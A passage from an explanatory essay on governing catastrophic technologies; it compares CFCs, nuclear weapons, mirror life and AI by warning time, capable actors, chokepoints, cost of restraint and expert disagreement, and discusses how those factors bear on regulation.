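| Warning time | Years | Perhaps weeks once someone has enough material | A decade or more before anyone can make it, but perhaps none after an escape | Months, if tests reveal the danger |
| Number of capable actors | Many users, none able to cause the disaster alone | Nine countries with weapons, and others that could build them | None yet, and few laboratories close | A few companies at the frontier, and many more people within months |
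| Chokepoint | A few chemical companies | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Rare skills, for now | Advanced chips, though fewer of them each year for a given ability |
| Cost of restraint | Low once substitutes existed | Moderate, since countries keep nuclear power and medicine | Low, since chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror organisms | Potentially very high |
| Where experts disagree | Little now; in the 1980s, over the cause of the ozone hole | How much credit the treaty deserves | Whether mirror bacteria would thrive, and whether to restrict mirror ribosomes | Nearly every row |

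These factors should not be added up as a score, because they bear on two different questions. The scale of the worst case, its reversibility and the warning time help determine whether review and response is enough. A chokepoint shows only that a stronger control might work. The number of capable actors is relevant to both questions, because more actors make a catastrophe more likely and a control harder to enforce.

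The disagreement about the danger of mirror life may matter less than it seems, because little would be lost by banning the creation of mirror bacteria even if the sceptics are right that they would starve in the wild. The dispute over mirror ribosomes is more serious, because restricting them would mean losing medical benefits.

Experts on AI disagree about the facts, including whether misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe and how long chip controls can contain a given ability. Even people who agreed on the facts could disagree about how much would be lost by holding AI back. On Jones's figures, someone who expects AI to double human lifespans should accept about six times as much risk of extinction as someone who expects it only to make people richer.
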